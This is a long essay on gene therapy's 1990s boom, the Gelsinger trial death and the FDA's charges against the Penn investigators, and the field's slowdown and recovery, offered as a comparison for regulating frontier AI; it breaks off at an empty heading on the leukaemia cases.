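# What gene therapy's boom, fatal setback and recovery suggest for AI safety regulation

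## Gene therapy before 1999, its overseers, and frontier AI in brief

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells. Doctors in the United States began the first approved treatment trial in 1990, and a decade of fast growth followed. In September 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Regulators tightened their oversight, the field slowed, and recovery took years. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, is now booming, and lawmakers have only begun to write rules for it. They face several tasks that gene therapy's overseers also faced: informing the people at risk, finding out about harm, releasing a product in stages, stopping it when something goes wrong, and keeping reviewers independent of the people they review.

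### How a vector carries a gene into a cell

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses as instructions, usually for making a protein. Some inherited diseases come from a fault in a single gene. In haemophilia, for example, the patient lacks a protein that makes blood clot. If doctors can get a working copy of the gene into enough cells, and the cells use it, the body can make the protein.

Getting the gene into cells is the hard part. Viruses reproduce by inserting their own genes into cells, so researchers adapt them to deliver the therapeutic gene. They put it in place of the genes that a virus needs to multiply and use the remaining shell as a carrier, called a vector. Thompson (2000), in *Human Gene Therapy*, an article in the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), likens the vector to a delivery truck. Doctors can take cells out of the patient, treat them with the vector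 in a laboratory and return them, or put the vector straight into the body. Either way, the new gene must then keep working, and often it does not, because the body switches it off or destroys it.

No vector of the 1990s did all of this well. Orkin and Motulsky (1995) compared the options in *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*, written for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. Most trials then used retroviruses, which splice the new gene into the patient's chromosomes. That could make the correction permanent, but retroviruses work only in dividing cells and insert the gene at random, which may damage another gene. Adenovirus, a cause of the common cold, is easy to handle and enters many kinds of cell, dividing or not. Its main drawback is that it provokes the immune system. Researchers had little experience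 with adeno-associated virus (AAV), on which many later therapies rely, partly because they had no good way to make large, pure batches.

### The trial phases and the four overseers

*Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D* (Patterson, 2000), testimony to a Senate subcommittee from the NIH official in charge of gene therapy oversight, describes the usual three phases of testing new treatments in people. Phase I trials test safety and toxicity, generally in a few people. In Phase II, investigators keep watching for harm but also look for signs of benefit, in a larger and more varied group. Phase III trials test whether the treatment works. A volunteer in a Phase I trial may get better, but investigators don't design the trial to bring that about or to detect it reliably.

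Four bodies reviewed a proposed gene therapy trial before anyone received a gene. Most drugs faced only two of them, the FDA and a local ethics committee, according to *Oversight of Gene Therapy* by BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association. The other two grew out of concerns in the 1970s, when scientists learned to join DNA from different species, halted some of their own experiments and asked for national oversight. The NIH responded by creating the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which wrote safety rules for laboratories and, from the late 1980s, reviewed proposals to put genes into people.

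Kenneth Culver, one of the physicians on the first treatment trial, described the order of approvals at a congressional hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Gene Therapy* (1994). Investigators went to their institution's two local committees, then to the RAC and the NIH director, and also to the FDA. The whole process took at least six to twelve months. The RAC had 25 members, nine of them from law, ethics and public policy, and met in public every three months. The FDA did most of its reviewing in private because it had to protect companies' trade secrets.

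| Body | What it covered | What it could forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board (IRB) | Research on people at its own institution | A trial there, or the use of a consent form it found wanting |
| Institutional biosafety committee | Work with recombinant DNA at its own institution | The use of a vector there |
| RAC, advising the NIH director | Institutions that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research | Until 1997, a trial at any such institution |
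| FDA | Every US trial, whoever paid for it | The start or continuation of a trial, by an order called a clinical hold |

From 1995 the RAC voted only on proposals that raised new questions. In October 1997 it lost its power to approve them, though it still discussed novel trials in public. The NIH could still penalize an institution by limiting or withdrawing its funding.

These powers worked only on investigators who came forward. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked to try gene therapy on patients. The university refused, and he treated patients in Israel and Italy instead. Thompson recounts that the experiments broke federal rules and did not help the patients, and that Cline was severely censured, but only afterward. Patterson acknowledged this dependence twenty years later, telling the senators that the protection of volunteers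 rested above all on the good judgment of the people running the trials.

### The boom

The first patient in an approved treatment trial was Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old from Ohio. Her body could not make adenosine deaminase (ADA), an enzyme without which the immune system fails. Culver and two NIH colleagues, Michael Blaese and French Anderson, took white blood cells from her, used a disabled mouse retrovirus to add a working ADA gene, and grew the cells. On 14 September 1990 they returned more than a billion of them to her through a vein, in 45 minutes. She received more infusions over the next two years. She had fewer infections, left the isolation in which her parents had kept her, and started school.

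At the 1994 hearing the committee's chairman presented her as "living proof that a miracle has occurred". But since 1988 she had also had weekly injections of the missing enzyme, a new drug called PEG-ADA, and she went on having them. Her father told the same hearing that he believed the drug had saved her life. Culver argued that the genes had helped, because her immune system was still short of normal after nearly two years on the drug alone and improved further after the infusions. Anderson later added that the dose had stayed the same while she grew, so that by 2000 it could hardly matter. Both inferences are reasonable, but the original trial had only two patients, both on the drug, and no comparison group, so nobody could say how much of the recovery the genes had brought about.

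Investigators went ahead before finding out. By June 1995 the RAC had approved 106 protocols (written trial plans), and 597 people had received genes. Cancer accounted for 63 of the first 90 protocols, more than inherited disease did. Public funding grew as quickly. NIH spending on gene therapy rose from $58 million in 1991 to an estimated $163 million for 1995, according to figures a congressman read out at the hearing. Orkin and Motulsky put it at about $200 million a year and estimated that industry was by then spending more than the NIH.

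Jeffrey Swarz, who followed biotechnology companies for the investment bank CS First Boston, told the committee that more than a dozen gene therapy firms had shares on the stock market and about twenty more were in private hands, most of them three or four years old. None of this money flowed smoothly. Swarz complained that biotechnology shares had fallen by about a third in the first half of 1994, which he blamed on talk of price controls in Washington, and that most of the firms could hardly raise capital. Larger companies soon stepped in. In July 1995 the Swiss drug maker Sandoz agreed to pay about $295 million for Genetic Therapy Inc., the firm that had made the vector for DeSilva's cells, as reported in The Pharma Letter's *Sandoz Acquires Genetic Therapy For $295 Million* (1995). When Chiron offered $95 million for another company, Viagene, BioWorld recorded a 60% jump in Viagene's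 shares in a day. "Many, many companies have scrambled to get into the race," an analyst said in Time's *Has Gene Therapy Stalled?*

Claims about gene therapy grew along with the money. In written testimony, Swarz listed "marked successes" against five diseases, including brain cancer, cystic fibrosis and an inherited form of very high cholesterol, and suggested that brain cancer alone could bring in $300 million a year. Culver predicted a revolution in medicine and savings of $2 billion a year on a handful of genetic disorders. According to BioWorld, Anderson said in 1995 that more than 600 patients had enrolled in trials without any "reported or reportable side-effects". Newspapers and magazines repeated much of this. Harold Varmus, then director of the NIH, later spoke of "hyperbolic claims by overly enthusiastic scientists and the journalists who listen to them", Strickland reported in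 BioWorld Today.

### The Orkin-Motulsky report

In the spring of 1995 Varmus asked a panel of scientists to judge whether the NIH was spending its gene therapy money well. Stuart Orkin, a blood and cancer specialist at Harvard, and Arno Motulsky, a geneticist at the University of Washington, chaired the panel and presented its findings on 7 December.

The panel's central finding was that no gene therapy protocol had definitively shown a benefit to patients, although more than a hundred had been approved. For the cholesterol disorder on Swarz's list, the panel called the results in five patients inconsistent and disappointing. It found that hardly anyone had run a trial capable of showing success, since most trials had no control group, no defined measure of improvement, and too few altered cells for an effect to show. It did not find that gene therapy had failed. Orkin and Motulsky objected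 even to the phrase "clinical trials" for what they regarded as small experiments.

The results were thin because all of the vectors had serious shortcomings and researchers knew too little about how they behaved in the body. In humans and other large animals, investigators were getting genes into 10% or fewer of the bone marrow stem cells they targeted. Nobody had yet permanently cured a genetic disease, even in a mouse, by adding genes to body cells after birth. The panel was also less confident than Anderson about side effects. Large doses of adenovirus had caused severe inflammation in patients with cystic fibrosis, a reaction that investigators had underestimated. The panel warned that gene therapy had not been used for long enough to rule out slower harms, including leukaemia caused by retroviruses inserting genes in the wrong place.

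The panel also criticised overselling, which it blamed on scientists and their sponsors in universities, government and industry. It feared a loss of public trust and, more immediately, harm to patients. People with cystic fibrosis might take less care of their lungs while they waited for a cure, and couples who risked having a child with a genetic disease might base their decisions on a treatment that did not exist. Orkin told the NIH's advisers that patients who expected gene therapy soon might ease off their existing treatment, which "can be destructive", according to The Cancer Letter's *Intramural PIs To Control Own Budgets, Have Greater Autonomy, Klausner Says* (1995). The panel warned companies that they would put the field at risk if they used premature trials and uncritical reports to attract investors.

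Companies disliked the report's tone. Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report* quotes Alan Smith, head of research at the biotechnology company Genzyme, who agreed that much basic research remained and that hype did not help. But he defended the incentive behind it, saying that "part of running a business is getting funded" and that biotechnology had faced the same accusation in its early days. James Wilson, who directed the gene therapy institute at the University of Pennsylvania and had also founded a gene therapy company, predicted that academic and commercial programmes would react to the report differently.

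The panel's criticism was severe, but it did not ask anyone to stop. It wanted more work on vectors and on the biology of disease, stricter trial design, and open competition with other research for funds. It argued that trials in people should continue because animals are poor guides to some human diseases and to the human immune response. It cited the inflammation in the cystic fibrosis patients as something investigators had learned only by treating people. The argument is respectable but uncomfortable, because it means that some volunteers will be exposed to a danger before anyone has measured it. In the same month, the RAC approved the Pennsylvania trial in which Gelsinger would die.

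Varmus believed that researchers had taken the advice. By mid-1999, Strickland reported, he could cite more basic research and funding 80% higher than in 1995. The number of trials was no longer growing rapidly, though it had not fallen.

Patterson's testimony of 2 February 2000, less than five months after Gelsinger's death, gives the best count of the field's trials. Investigators had registered 372 trials with the NIH, and more than 4,000 patients had taken part. 89% of the trials were in Phase I and 10% in Phase II, and three protocols had reached Phase III. About a quarter used adenovirus, as Gelsinger's had. Patterson thought "gene transfer" was a more accurate name than "gene therapy" until there was better evidence that anyone benefited. In the FDA's magazine, Woo (2000) looked back over the same ten years and called the expectations "grossly optimistic".

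### Frontier AI at the end of 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a computer program that has learned from vast amounts of text and other data, and it can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In December 2026 the strongest models available to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company may use a model among its own staff (internal deployment) or offer it to customers or the public (external deployment). The difference matters because the leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell, and AI already writes most of their code. Some developers also publish a model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run or alter such an open-weight model, and its developer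 cannot recall it. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier.

More than a billion people use AI, while about 4,000 had entered gene therapy trials in that field's first decade. Legislators have started to place duties on the companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The EU's AI Act also places duties on developers, and its provisions are taking effect in stages.

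## What went wrong in the trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger

The trial the RAC approved in December 1995 was for ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, a rare inherited disease. OTC is an enzyme that helps the liver turn ammonia, a waste product of protein, into urea, which the body can excrete. Without it, ammonia builds up in the blood and damages the brain. The gene lies on the X chromosome, so the disease is usually worst in boys, who have no second copy. A boy with no working enzyme goes into a coma within days of birth. Without a liver transplant, only about half of the children born with the disease reach age five, according to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*, and many of the survivors have severe mental impairment. People with a partial deficiency can partly control it with a low-protein diet and drugs.

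### The vector and the doses

*Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (Wilson, 2009) explains why the disease looked like a good first test of gene therapy aimed at the liver. The patient's liver is generally normal apart from one faulty gene, and a transplant corrects the disease, so a working gene in enough liver cells ought to correct it too. In mice, an early adenovirus vector corrected it almost completely for several weeks to a month. Wilson's institute at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) supplied the vector, and Wilson was the trial's sponsor, the person answerable to the FDA for it. He worked with Mark Batshaw, a paediatrician who had helped develop the standard drug treatment, and Steven Raper, the surgeon who looked after the volunteers in hospital.

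The early vector was also dangerous. Monkeys that received the highest dose developed severe liver damage and a clotting disorder, and within days they died or the researchers had to put them down. The team removed more of the virus's genes, and the new version did much less harm in mice. Wilson then set the trial's top dose 17 times below the dose of the old vector that had caused the severe reactions. He believed the better vector widened the real margin to a factor of between 100 and 1,000, but only the factor of 17 came from measurements in monkeys, and the rest was a guess that an improvement seen in mice would carry over to people. After discussions with the FDA, the team also gave the new vector to baboons at the trial's lowest and highest doses, and saw only minor, temporary changes in laboratory tests at the highest dose.

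The trial was a Phase I study, meant to find a safe dose rather than to treat anyone. Eighteen people took part in six groups between April 1997 and September 1999. The first group received 2 × 10⁹ virus particles per kilogram of body weight. Each later group received about three times the previous group's dose, up to 6 × 10¹¹ particles per kilogram, 300 times the starting dose.

Each volunteer had a single two-hour infusion through a tube that doctors threaded from the groin to an artery of the liver. The RAC had approved a different route. Some of its members had worried about sending so much virus straight into the liver's blood supply, and the researchers had agreed to infuse it into the general bloodstream instead. The FDA later asked them to go back to the liver artery, and nobody told the RAC. The FDA reasoned that the vector would reach the liver anyway, and that less of it might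 reach the rest of the body if it was infused there.

### Adults with mild disease, or dying newborns

The investigators first planned to treat newborn boys who were dying of the disease. After consulting doctors, patients' families and ethicists, including Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist in Wilson's own department, they instead chose adults with a mild form of the disease, who could decide for themselves. Parents whose baby has just gone into a coma cannot properly weigh up an experiment, and some would agree to anything. Doctors also may not be able to tell what harm the vector has done in a child who is already dying.

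The objection to enrolling adults is that they had little to gain and much to lose, since their disease was under control and nobody knew what the vector would do to them. One reviewer on the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee said in 1995 that the experiment would be more acceptable in children whose lives the disease threatened. The committee approved the protocol by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions.

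Steinbrook thinks either choice can be defended or criticised. The case for adults looks somewhat stronger given how little a newborn stood to gain. The early groups received very small doses, and the benefit in mice had faded within weeks. A baby who took part would probably also have lost the chance to receive the same vector later, because the immune system would have recognised and destroyed it. These are reasons not to enrol newborns, but they don't justify exposing people in fairly good health to the risk, and Wilson wrote in 2009 that he had come to question the decision. Because the volunteers could not benefit, the trial's safety rules mattered more.

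### From the infusion to the death

Jesse Gelsinger lived in Tucson, Arizona, and was the youngest person in the trial. He had a partial deficiency, because some of his cells carried a faulty OTC gene and others a normal one. Even so, in December 1998 his ammonia rose so high that he fell into a coma and needed a ventilator. He recovered, and by 1999 his doctors considered the disease generally controlled. He heard of the trial from his physician and took unpaid leave from his job to join it. His father remembered him saying that at worst he could die and "maybe help doctors figure out a way to save sick babies".

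On 13 September 1999 Gelsinger became the second person to get the trial's highest dose, 3.8 × 10¹³ particles of the vector. The first, a 19-year-old woman, had developed a fever, flu-like symptoms and some abnormal laboratory results, all of which passed. Patients on lower doses had reacted similarly. Signs of liver damage did not seem to be rising with the dose, and the researchers were "feeling very good", Batshaw said in The Scientist's *Investigators ponder what went wrong*. He compared Gelsinger's reaction to falling off a cliff.

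About 18 hours after the infusion, Gelsinger became confused and jaundiced. None of the other 17 volunteers had shown either sign. Inflammation then spread through his body. He developed disseminated intravascular coagulation, in which clots form throughout the blood vessels and use up the substances that stop bleeding. His lungs and other organs failed, and he died on 17 September, 98 hours after receiving the vector.

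The autopsy and later laboratory work pointed to a severe immune reaction to the vector. Gelsinger's blood contained high levels of interleukin-6 and interleukin-10, proteins that immune cells use to signal to one another. Pathologists found the vector in his liver, as expected, but also in his spleen, lymph nodes and bone marrow. A virus enters a cell by attaching to receptors on the cell's surface. An NIH report on adenovirus safety suggested that so large a dose, delivered straight to the liver, quickly filled the available receptors, and that the rest of the virus spilled into the bloodstream and set off the reaction in other organs. The FDA had hoped that delivering the virus through the liver artery would keep it in the liver, but if this explanation is right, it did not.

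Gelsinger's immune system seems to have reacted to the virus's outer shell. Atasheva and Shayakhmetov (2022), in *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors*, explain that the immune system treats even a disabled adenovirus as a real infection, partly because it recognises repeating structures in the shell. Wilson's own hypothesis is similar. The team had made the new vector safer by removing viral genes, but the vector kept its shell, which it needed to get into cells. The extra safety margin that Wilson had counted on in his reasoning about the dose may therefore never have existed for this kind of harm.

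*Fatal systemic inflammatory response syndrome in a ornithine transcarbamylase deficient patient* (Raper, Chirmule and colleagues, 2003), an account of Gelsinger's death, highlights the limits of animal studies, large differences between people, and a steep toxicity curve, where a modest increase in dose can greatly increase harm. The group before Gelsinger's had received a third of his dose without a life-threatening reaction.

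It is still unclear why he reacted and the woman before him did not. Wilson ruled out contamination of the vector. Somanathan, Calcedo and Wilson (2020), in *Adenovirus-Antibody Complexes Contributed to Lethal Systemic Inflammation in a Gene Therapy Trial*, proposed that antibodies from an earlier, natural adenovirus infection made Gelsinger's reaction worse by attaching to the vector and helping it enter dendritic cells, which trigger immune responses. In the laboratory, a blood sample taken from him before the infusion had this effect, while most of six samples from other people had a much weaker one. Baker and Herzog (2020), in *Did dendritic cell activation, induced by adenovirus-antibody complexes, play a role*, find the idea worth pursuing but urge great caution, since it rests on one patient and one stored sample.

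The protocol excluded people with many antibodies to the virus, but the limit was a titre (a measure of concentration) of 1,280. Gelsinger's was 80, so he clearly met that criterion.

### How far the FDA's charges can be relied on

FDA inspectors reviewed the institute's records between 30 November 1999 and 19 January 2000. Two days later, the FDA put the institute's trials on hold, citing serious deficiencies in oversight and monitoring (FDA, 2000). The institute defended itself in a reply on 14 February, but the FDA rejected it completely (BioCentury, *FDA blisters U Penn researchers*, 2000). The university said it was disappointed that the agency had discounted its answers (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *FDA rips into Penn gene study*, 2000).

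The fullest list of charges against Wilson as an investigator is in the FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000), a 15-page letter from that November. Wilson answered in writing in March 2001. Eleven months later the FDA (2002) restated the charges somewhat more narrowly and noted what he had conceded, but it had still made no final decision. No hearing tested the charges, and a civil settlement in 2005 ended the matter without an admission of wrongdoing.

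So these remain allegations in law. But many of the underlying facts are well established, because the inspectors took them from the institute's own files and Wilson later accepted them. In his 2009 article, he wrote that a number of the allegations "indeed had merit". He had agreed to write the article as part of the settlement, so its contrition may not be entirely sincere, but there is little reason to doubt the facts it admits.

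### Gelsinger's eligibility

Under the protocol, a volunteer's blood ammonia had to be below 70 micromoles per litre. The normal range is 15 to 35. Gelsinger's was 114 three days before the infusion and 91 the day before. Section 312.60 of the federal drug regulations requires investigators to follow the approved protocol, and in the FDA's view the team broke that rule by treating him.

Wilson does not deny that some readings were above the limit. He argues that ammonia fluctuates widely in this disease, that the investigators had not written down when it had to be below 70, and that Gelsinger's doctors thought the fluctuation clinically unimportant. He describes the readings as fluctuating around the threshold, which understates a reading of 114, more than 60% above it. The FDA replied that a patient's condition can change suddenly, so the measurements closest to the infusion matter most.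 Wilson conceded that the protocol did not allow doctors to waive the limit on clinical grounds.

The ammonia limit is the only rule the team broke that would clearly have kept Gelsinger from receiving the vector on 13 September. He might still have died if they had followed it, because the doctors could have waited for his ammonia to fall and infused him a week later, and nobody has shown that his ammonia contributed to the immune reaction. The limit would have been certain to protect him only if the team had permanently excluded him from the trial.

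Gelsinger was also treated earlier in his dose group than the FDA had agreed. In December 1996 Wilson had agreed with the agency by telephone that each group would include at most one man, who would always go third, because men with the deficiency may be more fragile than women. Wilson recorded the agreement in a memorandum to his team, but Gelsinger went second. Under the agreement, another woman would have received the top dose before him. The first woman had tolerated that dose, and the change in order would have saved him only if the second had reacted badly.

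### The stopping rule

The investigators graded side effects on a scale adapted from chemotherapy trials, calling Grades I and II "mild" and Grades III and IV "significant". They had a clear stopping rule: the study would "be halted" if even one patient had a Grade III reaction.

Grade III reactions began in the fourth group, whose dose was about a tenth of Gelsinger's. In June 1998 the level of liver enzymes in one volunteer's blood, a sign of liver damage, reached 7.9 times the upper limit of normal. Other Grade III reactions followed, including fevers and low blood phosphate. In November 2000 the FDA listed five volunteers with Grade III reactions that had no other explanation, and charged that Wilson had failed to stop the study after each reaction. By 2002 it was pressing the charge for only two of them, both with raised liver enzymes. This charge was also made under section 312.60.

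The FDA's own conduct weakens the charge. It acknowledged that Wilson had discussed Grade III reactions with its staff, and that after each report it had allowed him to enrol one more person. The institute had talked to the FDA before every earlier dose increase, but after the fourth group it sent a report and then raised the dose without doing so. The FDA complained about this in 2000, but it had the report, and its letter mentions no attempt to intervene at the time. The team had also rewritten the stopping section in 1998, but the FDA refused to count the new wording because Wilson had never submitted it.

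The local ethics committees knew much less. The trial was supposed to pause when two patients had Grade II reactions, until the investigators, the FDA and the committees at both Penn and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia had accepted an explanation. According to the FDA, the investigators failed to report such reactions to the committees properly. In August 1997 they told Penn's committee that no volunteer had had an adverse effect, although all three volunteers treated by then had had mild ones. On 9 August 1999, five weeks before Gelsinger's infusion, they wrote that "all participants have remained well", and a table attached to that letter listed three Grade III reactions as Grade II. The FDA charged all this under section 312.66, which covers reports to ethics committees. Wilson answered that later annual reports had given the correct figures. The FDA replied, persuasively, that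 for a year at a time the committee had been using wrong numbers to decide whether doses could keep rising.

If the team had obeyed the stopping rule, the trial would have paused more than a year before Gelsinger's infusion, and well below the dose that killed him. This was the best opportunity to change the trial's course. But the FDA had seen the liver results and let the next volunteer go ahead, and it might well have done so again after a pause. The enzyme levels returned to normal and did not resemble Gelsinger's later reaction. Better-informed committees might have demanded a lower maximum dose, or they might have accepted the same explanations. Obeying the rule would probably have delayed the top dose, but we cannot say that it would probably have prevented the death.

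### The monkeys

In October 1998, to prepare for a separate liver cancer trial, the institute gave monkeys about 10¹³ adenovirus vector particles per kilogram, roughly 17 times Gelsinger's dose. One monkey, which received the same vector as the OTC volunteers, showed signs of disseminated intravascular coagulation within two days but survived. Two others, which received related vectors, developed the disorder so severely that the researchers put them down within five days.

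The investigators discussed these results and decided that they added nothing to what the FDA and the RAC already knew from the earlier monkey deaths. They planned to mention them in the next annual report. But sponsors had 15 calendar days to report animal results that suggested a significant risk to people. The FDA reminded the whole field of this rule in its *Dear Gene Therapy IND or Master File Sponsor Letter*. The institute filed its report on 27 October 1999, nearly a year after the experiment and almost six weeks after Gelsinger's death, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*.

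Wilson later took responsibility for this decision and drew a lesson from it: "If you think about reporting – then do so!" His original reasoning had some basis, since everyone knew that very large doses of adenovirus could kill a monkey, but the earlier deaths had involved an older vector. The case for the trial's dose rested partly on the new vector being safer, so a clotting disorder in an animal that had received it was new and relevant information.

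Even so, a prompt report would more likely have led to questions than to a halt. The margin of 17 still applied, and monkeys given about the same dose as Gelsinger had shown only minor liver effects. The information would more likely have saved him if he had known of it, because he might have refused to take part. Wilson conceded to the FDA that the consent form should have mentioned the monkeys.

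The reassuring animal results may have been less reliable than they looked. In a later letter, the FDA alleged that the institute had tested the treatment's toxicity in monkeys with virus that was more than two years old and past its expiry date, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *IHGT Gets Another Warning from FDA*. Virus loses strength as it ages, so testing with old virus could make a dose look safer than it was. The FDA also alleged that the institute's pathology report understated the liver damage in two of the animals. It made both allegations under the rules of good laboratory practice, which govern animal safety studies. If the allegations are true, they matter more than the late report, because researchers used studies of this kind to choose the dose for people.

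### Changes made without notice, and tests not done

The investigators revised the protocol four times, with as many as 54 changes in a single revision. They listed the changes at the front of each new version for the ethics committees, but in 1997 they left out two important ones. They had raised the ammonia limit from 50 to 70 and dropped the rule that excluded people with a history of liver or vascular disease. The FDA found that a volunteer with a hereditary liver condition later entered the trial. It charged that these omissions also violated section 312.66, which requires investigators to have changes to a study reviewed. Wilson has accepted that the team did not adequately document and report its changes.

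Openness about the ammonia limit would not have helped Gelsinger, because his readings were too high under either version. Avoiding most of the smaller violations would not have helped him either, because they involved other volunteers. The team skipped some required blood tests and once waited only 14 days between two infusions after the FDA had asked for at least 30. These lapses are better evidence of how the institute worked than of why he died.

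The lack of one immune test is harder to dismiss. In every version of the protocol, the investigators promised to test blood for immune responses, including by measuring cytotoxic lymphocytes, the cells that kill infected cells. They still did not have that test working in April 2000. Wilson told the FDA that it was optional and that he had lacked the money and staff for it, but the FDA did not accept that it was optional. Nobody can say whether the test would have identified Gelsinger as being at higher risk. There is reason to doubt it, because the team attributed his death to the body's rapid first line of defence, which does not depend on these cells.

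Wilson also blamed a shortage of staff for the trial's problems in general. Each research nurse looked after up to three gene therapy protocols, and a quality group of at most seven people covered up to seven trials. He admitted that the study should not have gone ahead under those conditions. He also thought that making decisions in team meetings had made each person feel less accountable for them. He answered the suggestion of secrecy by pointing to 86 communications with the FDA before the trial stopped. He denied that the prospect of money had influenced any clinical decision.

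### Was the death foreseeable?

Penn said in an October 2003 statement that the death "was simply not foreseeable" given the scientific information available at the time. Wilson held much the same view in 2009, though he called the team's rule violations inexcusable. Steinbrook is more critical, and thinks the researchers, in their zeal to help patients, overlooked warnings that the treatment was unsafe.

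The investigators could foresee that a volunteer might be badly hurt, though not who or how. They knew that adenovirus could kill monkeys through liver damage and a clotting disorder. Their own consent form warned that liver inflammation might be life-threatening, and they had seen liver reactions serious enough to trigger their stopping rule. But nobody predicted that one volunteer would die at a dose another had already tolerated, and tests in baboons had shown no sign of it. The rules the investigators broke existed for that situation, and obeying them would have improved Gelsinger's chances without making the dose safe. A team that followed every rule could still have given the same dose of the same vector to another volunteer with the same susceptibility.

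## How gene therapy slowed and recovered, and why

Records suggest that after Gelsinger's death, private investors largely stayed away from gene therapy for about a decade, for several reasons, while researchers went on starting new trials at not much below the old rate. The usual account is that the death brought the whole field to a standstill. Live Science's *Science history* (2025) says it "stalled the field for a decade", and *CRISPR Gene Therapy* (Uddin, Rudin and Sen, 2020) dates the return to clinical trials to almost two decades after the early disasters. If they are right, anyone writing safety rules has to consider that an accident can delay a technology by ten years or more.

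### The number of new trials

The best count comes from a database that *The Journal of Gene Medicine* publishes. Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues (2004), in *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004*, compiled it from regulators' lists, published papers, conference talks and their own contacts. They counted these new trials worldwide:

| Year | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
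|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trials | 66 | 51 | 79 | 64 | 113 | 94 | 96 | 76 | 53 |

The number of new trials fell by about a sixth in 2000, the first full year after Gelsinger's death. But 1999 had been an exceptional year, and 2000 and 2001 each had more new trials than any year before 1999. Some of the 2000 trials were probably already under review when he died, but this is much less likely for the 2001 trials, since review took about a year at most. The number fell more steeply in 2002 and 2003, when technology shares had slumped and two children in a French trial had developed leukaemia.

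The figure for 2003 was also too low. Edelstein and colleagues counted 53 new trials that year, but they closed their count in January 2004, presumably before all of the 2003 trials had come to light. The database's 2007 update gives 81. New trials therefore fell by a little under a third from the 1999 peak, rather than the drop of more than half that the first count suggested. In *Gene therapies development*, Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues (2017) used a later version of the same database and found 117 new trials in 1999 and 120 in 2008.

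The field took nine years to pass its old peak, but it still added over 100 trials a year on average between January 2004 and 2012, when the total rose from 918 to more than 1,800. New trials dipped again between 2009 and 2012, then reached a record 163 in 2015. By March 2023 the database held 3,900 trials in 46 countries, according to *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide to 2023* (2024).

Trial counts are a poor measure of progress, because a study of six volunteers counts for as much as a study of six hundred. Up to 2004, 84% of the trials were in Phase I or a combined Phase I and II, and by 2015 only about 5% had gone beyond Phase II. Before anyone died, gene therapy had been starting roughly a hundred small trials a year without coming much closer to a treatment.

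### The money

Spending is harder to measure, because companies rarely disclose how much they spend on one technology. Kapoor and Klueter (2020), in *Progress and setbacks*, used patents as a stand-in. They compared each organisation's rate of gene therapy patent filing in 2003–2005 with its rate in 1998–2002, and found a drop of about 10%. The fall from the peak was probably larger, since the earlier period already includes bad years after Gelsinger's death.

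The average also combines opposite changes. By their estimates, universities and other public laboratories filed about 15% more patents than before, while established drug companies filed about 23% fewer and younger biotechnology firms about 29% fewer. Publicly traded firms cut back more than privately owned ones.

Other technologies can slump like this without a fatal scandal. Kapoor and Klueter also studied monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made versions of the proteins the immune system uses to recognise invaders. Around 1990, 15 of the 16 leading antibody drugs failed, mostly because they did not work well enough. Patenting then fell by about 24%, a bigger drop than gene therapy's. Antibodies later made up half of the world's ten best-selling drugs.

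Gene therapy's slump coincided with the collapse of internet shares between 2000 and 2002, which made money scarce for many young companies. Kapoor and Klueter doubt that this was the main cause, because antibody patenting did not fall in the same years. But by then companies were selling antibodies at a profit and had no gene therapies to sell, so nervous investors had good reason to keep backing antibodies and drop gene therapy even if no volunteer had died. The study also treats 1999 to 2002 as a single period of bad news, so it cannot separate the effect of Gelsinger's death from that of the leukaemia cases.

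Companies left the field for different reasons. Merck and Pfizer shrank or sold their gene therapy units. Avigen, a Californian firm working on haemophilia, stopped funding AAV research in the mid-2000s. Its chief executive told BioWorld that the results had not been disappointing but that the technology "needs to be mature". A chief executive would probably say this even if the results had been disappointing, so the statement is weak evidence of why Avigen stopped.

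The decline of Targeted Genetics, in Seattle, is easier to explain. Its main product, a treatment for cystic fibrosis, failed, and greater public confidence would not have changed that. The company was one of more than 100 that entrepreneurs founded during the boom, according to Xconomy's *Targeted Genetics, Mainstay of Gene Therapy, Faces Likely Shutdown*. It spent 15 years and at least $40 million on the treatment and gave up in March 2005, after a trial in 102 patients found that they breathed no better, even for a month. By 2009 the company was close to shutting down.

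David Bodine, who headed the American gene therapy society in 2009, also played down the effect of the scandals. In Xconomy's *David M. Bodine Q&A* (2009), he said he thought the companies had suffered more from a downturn across biotechnology that began in 2003 than from anything specific to gene therapy. Work continued but took longer and longer, and projects ready for patients were waiting for grants. NIH funding for gene therapy had been flat for five years at about $264 million a year, of which only $16 million went to clinical trials.

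Whether that is a cut depends on the starting year. If the figures all count the same things, and given the 80% rise that Varmus reported in 1999, the budget of the 2000s was well above the 1995 budget but between a tenth and a quarter below the 1999 budget, before adjusting for inflation. *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* describes a sharp decline in research grants, which may be true of particular programmes, but total funding does not seem to have collapsed.

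Investors returned from about 2012, according to *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?*. BioCentury's *Gene therapy's coming of age* (2015) reported that they had put almost $6 billion into the field in the 18 months to July 2015. It is therefore fair to say that private money was scarce for a decade, but misleading to attribute the whole decade to one death.

### The children who developed leukaemia

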